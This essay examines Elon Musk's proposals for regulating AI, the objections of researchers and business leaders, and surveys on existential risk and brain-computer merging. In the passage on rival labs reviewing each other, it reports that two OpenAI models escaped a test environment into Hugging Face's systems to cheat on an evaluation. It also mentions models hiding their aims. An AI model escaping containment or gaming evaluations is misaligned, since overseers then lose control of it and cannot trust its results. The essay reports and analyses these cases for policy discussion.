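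In a later conversation with Rogan, Musk again left open whether a regulator could forbid a project or only report on it. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that somebody has to tell Facebook, Google or Tesla whether what they're doing is okay, "or at least report back to the public".

Musk's largest omission was other countries. An American agency couldn't inspect a laboratory in Beijing, and strict rules at home might help less careful developers abroad get ahead. According to Preliasco, Allison Duettmann thought it would be impossible to stop states and corporations from developing AI, so the task was to make sure they did it responsibly. That would require an international agreement, and in these years Musk did not explain how to reach one.

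### The objections of the time

Many people thought regulation was premature. When Musk spoke to the governors in 2017, Doug Ducey of Arizona said he was surprised to hear a call for rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. The insight stage is a good answer to this objection, because a committee that only studies AI doesn't restrict anyone. It also helps with a problem that the British academic David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, society could easily change how it develops but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, too many people depend on the technology for change to be easy. Studying AI early is the least burdensome way to learn about its harms while society can still easily act on the knowledge.

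Others, including Zuckerberg, feared holding back useful AI. In 2016 a Stanford panel of AI specialists had called it misguided to regulate "AI" in general, since the risks of a medical program and a drone have little in common. Musk's distinction between narrow AI and superintelligence could have answered this objection. But he proposed an agency to oversee "anything related to AI", which was the approach the panel had warned against. A narrower proposal would have been easier to defend.

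Governments may well have lacked the skill, too. The people who understood the most advanced systems worked for a handful of companies, which paid far more than any ministry could. A year or two of study would help, but only if the committee could hire such people and see unpublished work. Musk didn't ask for either in these interviews.

The objection he took most seriously was regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the agency meant to regulate them. He raised it himself with Fridman, citing the tobacco industry's long fight against smoking restrictions and carmakers' resistance to seat belts. Both examples count against his agency, because AI companies would have at least as much money for lobbying as carmakers did, and his plan gave them a part in writing the rules. When Rogan said he doubted that a government agency could do the job, Musk replied that capture was possible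 but less likely with a government body than with an industry one. Without outside control, he said, "the inmates are running the asylum". He argued only that having an agency was better than not having one, and admitted that a significant risk would remain.

This is a sensible standard. An agency doesn't have to make superintelligence safe to be worth having, provided it catches some dangerous mistakes and doesn't cause worse ones. But this standard is much lower than the one people trust the FAA to meet when they board a plane.

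### "Including Tesla"

In February 2020 *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation of OpenAI, reporting that the company had promised openness but become secretive and competitive. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board two years earlier, replied on Twitter on 17 February that OpenAI "should be more open", then added, "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla." When someone asked whether national governments or a global body should do it, he answered "Both" (Digital Trends, 2020).

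The thread improved on the earlier proposal because "advanced AI" is a narrower target than "anything related to AI". Including Tesla also answered a suspicion that Musk wanted rules only for his competitors. But the tweet about Tesla carried no risk for him, because no government was about to act on it. And "all orgs" may not cover important people who work on their own. According to *Elon Musk wants more stringent AI regulation, including for Tesla*, one of the people who responded was the programmer John Carmack, who had recently cut back his work at Facebook to pursue general AI by himself.

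The same article reports that Musk said his confidence in Dario Amodei on safety was "not high". Amodei was then a senior researcher at OpenAI. He left with several colleagues to start the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and Musk's opinion of him later changed greatly.

Musk got on badly with regulators in these years. In August 2018 he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued him for misleading investors, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. Recode's *Best of* (2018) lists the dispute among the topics of the Swisher interview in which he proposed a government committee on AI. That December, he told *60 Minutes* that he did not respect the SEC.

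Musk also had disputes with car safety officials. In April 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash involving Autopilot because the company had released information about it without the board's approval. That October NHTSA ordered Tesla to stop making misleading claims about its Model 3, including that the car had the lowest probability of injury of any vehicle the agency had tested. In the later Rogan interview, a few minutes after asking for an AI regulator, Musk again said that Tesla had "the lowest probability of injury of any cars they ever tested".

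Musk's view of government's role reconciled these positions. He told Rogan that government should be "the referee on the field", not a player, and that California had more referees than players. In the 2018 interview he had complained that Los Angeles was a terrible place to dig tunnels, mostly because of the paperwork. Someone can support regulation and still object to particular decisions by regulators. In January 2021, Musk said the FAA's space division had a "fundamentally broken regulatory structure" but its aircraft division was fine.

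The record still matters for his proposal because a safety agency would have to announce unwelcome findings about companies, and the companies would have to accept them. NHTSA announced such a finding about a sentence in Tesla's advertising, and Musk kept repeating it. An AI regulator would have to make a larger demand, telling him or someone like him to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

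### From a pause to a courtroom, 2023 to 2025

ChatGPT made AI regulation a mainstream subject. In March 2023, Musk told Tesla investors that "some kind of, like, regulatory authority" should oversee AI development (Mollman, 2023). That month he also signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The proposed pause went further than his position in 2017, when he denied wanting to stop anything. He was also setting up xAI when he signed the letter.

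Musk said at a conference in France that June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", but wanted to put his view on record. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, collects the objections. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the fear of AI, thought the research would happen in China instead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to stop alone. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, said the pause was "not plausibly implementable".

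Pichai's point is an argument for government action, because a law can make every company in a country stop at once. Hinton's point is harder to answer without a treaty. The letter had one advantage over Musk's earlier plan, because a pause would have held the technology still while people studied it. But six months is a short time for that study, since Musk had thought a committee would need up to two years.

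In autumn 2023, Musk again argued that AI needed a referee. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) reports that on 13 September he attended the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a private meeting between senators and technology leaders, and told them that AI could do great good but also destroy civilisation. On 2 November, at Britain's AI Safety Summit, he told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that regulation "will be annoying" but that "having a referee is a good thing". *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'* (Seal, 2023) reports that he praised Sunak for inviting China. China was one of 28 countries that signed a declaration at the summit warning of catastrophic harm from AI. The declaration was not binding, but it was the first sign that other countries might cooperate on the problem.

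Musk's most convincing support for regulation came in August 2024, when he said California should "probably" pass a bill called SB 1047, which he described as a tough call that would upset some people. The bill supplied much of what his own proposal lacked. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and pay for outside audits, and it would have let the state sue them. OpenAI opposed the bill, but Musk supported it even though xAI was building models of the size it covered, so this time he was backing rules that could cost him money. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of how they were used.

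Musk said in the same post that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. His public remarks on the subject go back only to 2014.

After that he said less in favor of regulators. In early 2025 he led the Trump administration's drive to cut government spending, and NHTSA lost some of the staff who oversaw automated driving as a result. In July xAI agreed to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. By September he had concluded that the government was "basically unfixable", according to The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025).

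In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violated its right to free speech. The following April it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Neither law has much to do with superintelligence, so a person could oppose both and still want the agency that Musk described to Fridman. The California case is harder to reconcile with that proposal, because disclosure is the mildest form of insight. Musk's best defence is that he wanted officials to have that insight, while a published summary also informs xAI's competitors.

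### Rivals as referees

In July 2026 Musk proposed something much closer to self-regulation (The Economist, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). The leading AI companies would hold a call every week or two to discuss safety. Before one of them released a model far more capable than any other, its competitors would get a week or two to test it online for dangers, without receiving the model itself. If the competitors found a serious problem and the developer refused to deal with it, they would tell the government, which could limit the release. Musk wanted the leading Chinese companies to take part too, with the Chinese government playing the same role in China.

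He had suggested this to Demis Hassabis, who had just published a plan for a regulator run jointly by government and industry. Musk thought officials without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to tell whether a model was safe to release, but competitors would know what to look for and "keep each other honest". He cited Anthropic's model Mythos, whose release the US government had restricted because of its ability to find security flaws. According to Musk, Amazon spotted the problem, which no official had noticed, and called the White House.

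This answers the objection about skill and could start almost at once. It also contradicts what he had told Rogan, that an industry body was more likely to be captured. He now recommended the film industry as a model, because its own association decides which films are suitable for children. The comparison isn't reassuring, because a wrong rating lets a child see an unsuitable film but doesn't endanger the wider public.

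Competitors don't always have a reason to be honest either. Suppose five companies review each other's models. If one reports a real but costly problem in a rival's model, the rival loses a month of sales and may report a problem in return. All five would earn more by overlooking each other's less obvious faults, and the public would bear the risk. A company could also exaggerate a danger to delay a rival that was ahead. An independent reviewer avoids both problems.

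Another weakness is that a review just before release would not cover what happens during internal testing. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in the week of the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it to cheat on an internal evaluation. A week of questions over the internet is also unlikely to expose a machine that is hiding its aims.

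Musk could have begun more modestly by having xAI join the Frontier Model Forum. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already shared information about threats through the Forum, although they didn't share unreleased models. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that xAI was not a member.

He told the same interviewer that even if there were a stop button for AI, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. When reminded that he had asked for a slowdown in 2023, he said he was just one of about 500 people who had signed the open letter. It in fact had more than 1,000 signatures within days and eventually more than 30,000.

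Musk supported a slowdown again less than two months later. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei feared AI systems which improve themselves could outrun their developers' ability to control them, and that he cited the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. He also wanted a formal partnership between the laboratories and government. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier". Musk's whole response, according to Brewster (2026), was the three words quoted in the article's headline, *'Dario is right'*.

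Musk didn't strictly contradict himself, because slowing down is different from pressing a stop button. The news about OpenAI's models also came out after he recorded the July interview. But his three-word endorsement doesn't show which of Amodei's measures he accepted, how much slower he thought development should go or whether xAI would slow down first. It mattered mainly because laboratories could no longer use the excuse that Musk, Altman or Amodei would refuse on principle to discuss a slower pace.

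### The committees that governments did set up

The United States created a committee much like the one Musk wanted while he was still asking for it. In August 2018 Congress established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. After more than two years of study, the commission published a final report in 2021 that discussed the risks, but its main concern was losing to China, and it recommended far more government spending on AI. Musk had assumed that officials who understood AI would want to restrain it, but the commissioners mostly wanted more of it.

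The Senate's AI Insight Forum of 2023 had no staff to keep studying the subject after its meetings ended. Britain's AI Safety Institute, launched around the time of the summit and later renamed the AI Security Institute, is a closer match for the first stage of Musk's proposal. It employs technical specialists, and developers let it test some models before release, but the government gave it no legal power to block them. The United States set up a similar institute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit unreleased models for government oversight. No American agency approves AI models the way the FAA approves aircraft.

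The European Union has come closest to carrying out the full sequence. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. It proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the law came into force in 2024. Since August 2026 an AI Office has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

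Europe ended up with the committee, rules and agency Musk had asked for, but the process took eight years. The 2021 draft sorted AI mainly by its use, such as hiring or policing, and had almost nothing about models that can do many kinds of work. Lawmakers had to add rules for those models during negotiations, largely after ChatGPT appeared. Europe's experience suggests that Musk's plan was politically possible and gave officials real powers over the companies. But it took nearly as long as the ten years he had told Rogan would be too late, and nobody at the AI Office has a test that could show a superintelligence to be safe.

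## How did AI researchers and business leaders answer Musk?

Many AI researchers did not think superintelligence needed regulating yet, which Musk attributed to how they saw their own intelligence. At SXSW in 2018, he said that AI experts define themselves by their intelligence and so dislike the idea of a smarter machine. In Shanghai in 2019, GeekWire reports, he said their biggest mistake was "assuming that they're intelligent", and that many "cannot imagine something smarter than themselves". In July 2020, he told Maureen Dowd that very smart people don't think a computer can ever match them, which he called "hubris and obviously false".

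### Were the experts too vain to see the danger?

Oren Etzioni argued that existing AI was too limited to justify the worry, and Yann LeCun argued that being intelligent doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Even if all of Musk's critics were as vain as he thought, these arguments would be no weaker. A critic could likewise say that Musk overrates what cleverness can do because it made him rich, but that wouldn't be evidence about AI either.

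The idea that a failure of imagination kept researchers calm doesn't fit the evidence well. At Asilomar in 2017, each panellist who answered before Musk said superintelligence was possible, and several of them were AI researchers. In a 2024 survey by University College London (UCL), 51% of AI researchers said their field would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). AGI is less than superintelligence, so some of the 51% may have imagined a machine only as clever as themselves. But those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to favour fast development and to expect more benefits than risks. If a failure of imagination kept researchers calm, this group should have been more worried than the others.

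A more promising explanation is that many experts don't know the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts in which about 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, on which much of Bostrom's case depends. Someone can be excellent at building neural networks without having come across the idea, and would then probably hear Musk's warning as a story about robots that hate people. If this is the problem, explaining the argument is more likely to help than calling the experts fools.

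Musk had a stronger case against their forecasts. Metz reports that two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, LeCun called such a machine unlikely. That is a good reason to give less weight to experts who say a development is decades away. LeCun's mistake had little to do with vanity, though, because his own laboratory was working on a Go program and its researchers would have been delighted to succeed first.

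### The debate with Jack Ma

Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, debated Musk on stage at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019. Wired later published an edited transcript. Ma told the audience he was "not a tech guy" and thought more about life. He said "street-smart" people like himself would never be scared of AI, and Musk replied that this sounded like "famous last words".

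Ma did not believe that people could make something smarter than themselves. "I never saw a computer invent a human being," he said. Musk pointed to evolution, which is a good counterexample because natural selection has no intelligence and still produced people. Chess is a more familiar one, since programmers who would lose to a decent club player have written programs that beat the world champion.

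Ma could have replied that those programs were better than people at only one thing. That was true in 2019, but it would make his claim a description of the technology at the time rather than a law of nature. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that the technology has since changed significantly. The most advanced AI can now program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long periods. Conitzer thinks this makes it plausible that AI systems could design their own successors, as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. People would then only have to make the first machine in the series, and would never have to make anything far smarter than themselves.

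GeekWire also took Ma to be implying that people would keep the machines under control because they had invented them. But inventing something doesn't guarantee control over it. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. The program had no intelligence and he understood every line of it, but it spread much faster than he had intended and jammed thousands of machines, and he couldn't stop it.

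Ma also argued that cleverness isn't wisdom. He thought a computer might be clever, but that wisdom comes from living among people. The difference is real, and Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis already allows for it, but it doesn't support Ma's conclusion. Bostrom fears a machine that is very clever and has no wisdom. Ma needed to show that the wise reliably prevail over the clever, and the history of fraud suggests that they don't.

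Ma was most convincing about games. He thought it "stupid" to call machines smarter than people because they win at Go, and argued that nobody feels humiliated when a car outruns a sprinter. People hold races and chess tournaments to compete with each other, and he said he never played chess or Go against a computer. This is true of sport, and chess clubs have survived decades of unbeatable software. He was also right that winning at Go doesn't prove general intelligence.

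But Musk had cited games as evidence of what machines could do, and whether people enjoy losing to them doesn't affect that evidence. Ma could refuse to play Go with a computer, but a trader whose competitors use better software can't opt out in the same way, nor can a country whose rivals have better weapons. The car, which Ma had mentioned, put many coachmen out of work even though people didn't race against it.

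Musk argued more broadly that the list of intellectual tasks people do better than computers gets shorter every year and will soon be empty. The first claim has held up very well. Several tasks that reasonably belonged on the list in 2019, such as writing a working program from a short description, have since come off it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a list can shrink every year without ever becoming empty if the remaining tasks are the hardest ones or ones for which people simply prefer a person. The number left also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. For Musk's purposes, the length of the list matters less than whether it still includes the tasks people need to supervise machines, such as noticing that a plausible report is false.

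He also described humanity as a "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On this view, a biological species had to come first and build silicon chips, because chips can't evolve on their own. In his 2014 tweet he had hoped that this was not humanity's role, but in Shanghai he offered it as a way of understanding history. The comparison is not evidence about the future. A programmer writes a boot loader to start an operating system, but nobody made people to start up computers. The comparison also doesn't settle what would happen to us afterwards, since a computer normally keeps its boot loader and runs it again at the next start.

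Some of Ma's optimism didn't conflict with Musk's fears. Ma expected that within 20 or 30 years people could get by on three four-hour days a week, which is compatible with any view about who controls superintelligence. GeekWire notes that the forecast struck some people in China as grimly ironic, because Ma had praised the "996" schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, which is six times as long.

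Ma was scornful of prediction in general, saying that 99.99% of people's predictions about the future had been wrong. "Including that one?" Musk joked. Ma had a point, but it applied to both men. Most of the dates Musk has predicted have been wrong, and Ma had himself predicted a three-day week. Even if nobody can foresee what AI will do, that is no reason to expect it to be safe.

### "Facebook sucks"

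In May 2020 the American broadcaster CNBC reported that AI researchers had a low opinion of Musk's remarks about their field. *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism* (Smith, 2020) repeats several of their comments. An AI executive said that "a large proportion of the community think he's a negative distraction". A researcher at a British university disliked him "because he makes up such nonsense", but admitted to being puzzled that he went on to deliver extraordinary things. All the people quoted were anonymous, and the executive offered no evidence about the rest of the community. But the executive wanted anonymity because their company might work for one of Musk's businesses. If others had the same worry, researchers may have criticised him less in public than in private.

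Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, tweeted under his own name that many people in the field would be happy to criticise Musk publicly, and that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about when he talks about AI". He wrote that there was no such thing as AGI and that "we are nowhere near matching human intelligence". In a follow-up reproduced by TNW, a technology news site, he accepted that AI carried many risks but said Musk talked about the wrong ones, "distracting us from the real issues (eg fairness)".

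Rogers (2020), *'Facebook sucks'*, dates Musk's reply to 14 May and quotes all of it in the title. LeCun, who Pesenti said agreed with him, pointed out that Tesla's engineers still needed PyTorch, a free set of machine-learning tools developed mainly at Facebook. This was true, but neither his reply nor Musk's had much to do with superintelligence.

Pesenti's claim that AI was far from matching human intelligence was reasonable on the evidence at the time, but two weeks later OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. Within a few years, GPT-3's successors were doing a lot of work that Pesenti's readers would have said required human intelligence. This progress didn't affect his complaint about fairness, which deserved a proper answer. Musk could have answered by asking whether Pesenti thought Musk's warnings had taken any money, staff or attention away from fairness research.

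### Does talk of superintelligence crowd out present harms?

The harms Pesenti had in mind were real and already observable. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess people's sex from photographs. The worst was wrong about nearly 35% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

Critics still make Pesenti's charge. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the view that speculation about the future draws discussion, research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) says that talk of extinction "distracts from what's really going on".

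One version of the charge is that members of the public who hear about extinction will worry less about everything else. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their participants who had read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about current harms.

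The experiments don't cover money, expert staff or parliamentary time, which are closer to being fixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see. This is the more serious version of the charge, because ministers can run out of time even when voters are able to worry about two things at once.

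The distraction argument also depends on a causal claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) states it as the premise that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT increased investment and the investment made people worry about existential risk. It also questions whether more hype would necessarily distract anyone, since companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. It accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while praising self-regulation could distract from present harms.

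Governments paid very little attention to superintelligence in 2020, which counts against Pesenti's charge that warnings about it diverted official attention. Neither the first draft of Europe's AI Act nor the American commission on AI was mainly concerned with it. The charge became more plausible in 2023, when Britain focused its summit and institute largely on catastrophic risk, but by then ChatGPT had changed the debate about AI.

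The two kinds of danger also overlap. Metz quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling Congress in 2018 that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand". This is already a problem when a bank can't explain why its software refused a loan, and it is more dangerous when a laboratory can't tell what goal its most capable model is pursuing. The same research could help both.

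The anonymous executive cited by CNBC made a better complaint than Pesenti, saying that Musk veered between fearing AI and hyping it, and so gave the public an unrealistic idea of what it could do. Overestimating AI can harm people even without superintelligence. For example, a driver who has heard that cars will soon drive twice as safely as people may stop watching the road in a car that can't yet do so.

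### A fringe argument?

Etzioni made the most sweeping claim about what researchers thought at an exclusive conference that Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos, held in Palm Springs, California, in March 2018. Metz had a recording. The roboticist Rodney Brooks debated the dangers of AI with the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris, who argued that because the world was in an arms race, researchers might not have time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks replied, and suggested that the argument was unscientific because nobody could prove it right or wrong. Etzioni then took the stage and attacked Harris for three minutes. He said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea that it was time to start worrying was "very much a fringe argument".

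Brooks's objection was partly right. The claim that superintelligence might destroy us includes no date, and no observation would refute it. But the claim that people will manage superintelligence safely is just as hard to test beforehand, so the objection doesn't favour Brooks over Harris.

Metz's own reporting doesn't fit Etzioni's description. Metz quotes Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist, as saying of the systems his field was building that "we cannot understand their impact". DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety research groups by then, and their leaders thought the technology behind AlphaGo offered a path to superintelligence.

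One of those leaders, Demis Hassabis, considered both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, but his advice was closer to Musk's. He said that the threat had not arrived, and that researchers should "use the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare for the decades ahead. Toby Walsh, replying in 2017 to Musk's speech to the governors, told Scharping that superintelligence didn't worry him much because "a healthy research community" was working on keeping it safe. Some of those researchers had funding from Musk.

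Business leaders and industry researchers were often blunter. According to TNW, LeCun called Musk "nuts" for wanting AI regulation, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, said he was "exactly wrong" because AI would make people smarter. Bill Gates dismissed Musk's talk of a third world war and told people not to panic. Metz also lists Gates among those concerned about machines more intelligent than people, which is consistent with that advice. Schmidt's remark is compatible with Musk's warnings too, because AI could make people smarter for years before it surpassed them.

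The journalist Kelsey Piper defended the substance of Musk's concern in a November 2018 Vox article, copied on NowComment. She wrote that he was "hardly alone", and that AI scientists at Oxford and Berkeley and many researchers with groundbreaking results agreed that AI could be very dangerous. She saw no conflict between his fear of AI and his enthusiasm for technology, because the people who expect the most from AI have the most reason to prepare for it.

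Her comparison of deploying AI to a rocket launch, in which everything has to be right before anyone says "go", is weaker. That is true of a single launch, but rocket developers can try again after a failure, and SpaceX lost its first three rockets before the fourth reached orbit. Musk and his critics disagreed about whether AI developers would also be able to try again.

### What the surveys found

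Whether a view is "fringe" depends on how many people hold it, so surveys can test the claim. In 2016, Etzioni had asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, more than nine in ten said it was over 25 years away or would never come. Only a quarter said never, however, and he did not ask whether it would be dangerous.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 170 experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of reaching a high human level by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Many of them had attended conferences on general AI or its philosophy, so they were more likely than most researchers to take the subject seriously.

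Katja Grace, who led surveys at the research group AI Impacts, sought the views of more ordinary researchers. She and her colleagues (2018) wrote to 1,634 people who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The team also described to respondents Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine may pursue a goal its makers specified badly. About 70% said this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

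Etzioni was therefore wrong if he meant that AI scientists saw no danger, but much closer to the truth if he meant that few of them thought it urgent. The results had been public for nearly a year when he spoke.

| Survey | Replies | Main result on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | About a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
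| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered this question | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, for extinction or similarly severe loss of power |
| UCL, 2024 | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |

The 2023 figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53% would have the same median and mean. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how Grace's team worded the question.

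Scientific American reports that critics objected to the survey's sample and to its wording, since a question about extinction already suggests that extinction is a serious possibility. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's reliability. The results depend greatly on who answers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put a similar question to their audience beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%, but people who attend an event about existential risk are not typical of the public or of AI researchers.

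In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid leading questions. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, and 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

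The survey question doesn't fully support that conclusion. A researcher who worries most about one risk may still think another has a 5% chance of happening and want something done about it. No worry on the list reached 11%, so 3% is not as far below the others as it sounds. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human direction, as a separate category, with 4.0%. Together, the two categories come to about the same share as jobs. The sample is also weak, since only about 5% of the people they emailed finished the questionnaire.

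The surveys of 2023 and 2024 are compatible. Most researchers were mainly concerned with other things, but a large share of them thought there was a real chance of catastrophe. They treated the danger as a respectable minority concern in one survey and as an ordinary background risk in the other, so it was not a fringe concern in either.

None of this makes Musk's own estimates mainstream. Smith quotes him as putting the chance of making AI safe at only "five to 10 percent". That is far gloomier than the median researcher's view, even though failing to make AI safe needn't mean extinction. The 10–20% chance of disaster that he accepted from 2024 is quite ordinary by comparison. Shendruk's objection applies to all these numbers, since nobody has data on how often superintelligence destroys a civilisation. A survey can show what researchers believe, which is enough to test Etzioni's remark,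 but not whether they are right.

By 2026 his remark was also out of date on urgency. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao. Facebook's parent company, Meta, had made Zhao chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, five years after Pesenti called AGI a meaningless concept. Zhao wrote that the laboratories were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

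In September the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Signatures and statements like these come from people who chose to speak, so they can't show what most researchers think. Better evidence comes from a survey reported in November, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

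## Were merging with AI and truth-seeking AI workable answers to the danger?

Regulation and a slower pace both require governments or rival companies to cooperate. Musk had two other ideas that he hoped would work even without cooperation. From 2017 he proposed merging with AI, linking brains to computers so closely that AI becomes part of a person's thinking. From 2023 he also proposed truth-seeking AI, meaning an AI built to understand the universe, and he reasoned that this goal would lead it to preserve humanity.

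### The case for merging

Musk gave his fullest explanation of merging with AI to Joe Rogan in September 2018, just after saying that nobody would control AI. "If you can't beat it, join it," he said in The Singju Post's transcript. He considered anyone with a phone a cyborg already, because they could answer almost any factual question, do any calculation and keep a perfect record in pictures and video. He saw the connection between person and phone as the problem. People take in a lot through their eyes but send most things out through their fingers, and he thought phones had made this worse by replacing ten fingers with two thumbs. He called the connection a "tiny straw" and said Neuralink would turn it into a giant river.

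He then described the mind as layers, with the emotional limbic system at the bottom and the cortex, which thinks and plans, above it. He said the cortex is much smarter but spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy, and that people are glad to have both. AI would be a third layer that served the other two, provided the link was fast enough that the AI did not "de facto separate" from its owner. Anyone who wanted this could have it, he said, because they would earn so much more afterwards. If billions of people had it, the future would follow "the sum of human will".

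Two months later he told Axios that merging would bring a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on it. He therefore meant merging to deal with both uncontrolled AI and AI controlled by a small group.

Neuralink's public events were mostly about medicine, but in San Francisco in July 2019 Musk said, "This is going to sound pretty weird," and promised that people would "achieve symbiosis with artificial intelligence" (Bloomberg, *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it's ready for brain surgery*, 2019). At that point, according to Scientific American, the company had a set of up to 3,072 flexible electrodes and a surgical robot to put them in the cortex. *Neuralink event as it happened* (Cuthbertson, 2020) quotes Musk's order of work, with brain diseases first and "a well-aligned future" later. In August 2020 Neuralink showed a pig named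 Gertrude with a coin-sized implant that picked up signals from her snout. Musk again named coexistence with AI as the long-term purpose, but no person had a Neuralink implant until January 2024.

The comparison with the cortex is Musk's main reason for thinking that something very clever would go on serving something much simpler. But the cortex has no alternative, because it shares a skull and a blood supply with the limbic system and dies when the limbic system does. An AI running in a data centre loses nothing if its human partner disconnects. Musk saw the difficulty, since he made it a condition that the AI must not separate, but he expected a fast connection to prevent this. The speed of a connection doesn't stop the AI from ending it.

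### How fast the link is now

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English text carries few bits per character because the next letter is often predictable. After "th", for example, most readers can guess it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses a figure of about one bit per character. At five characters to a word, an expert typist writing 120 words a minute produces about 600 bits a minute, or 10 bits a second. Someone narrating clearly produces about 13 bits a second.

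Musk was right that typing with thumbs is slow. Palin and colleagues (2019) tested more than 37,000 volunteers typing on phones and found an average speed of 36 words a minute, or 3 bits a second.

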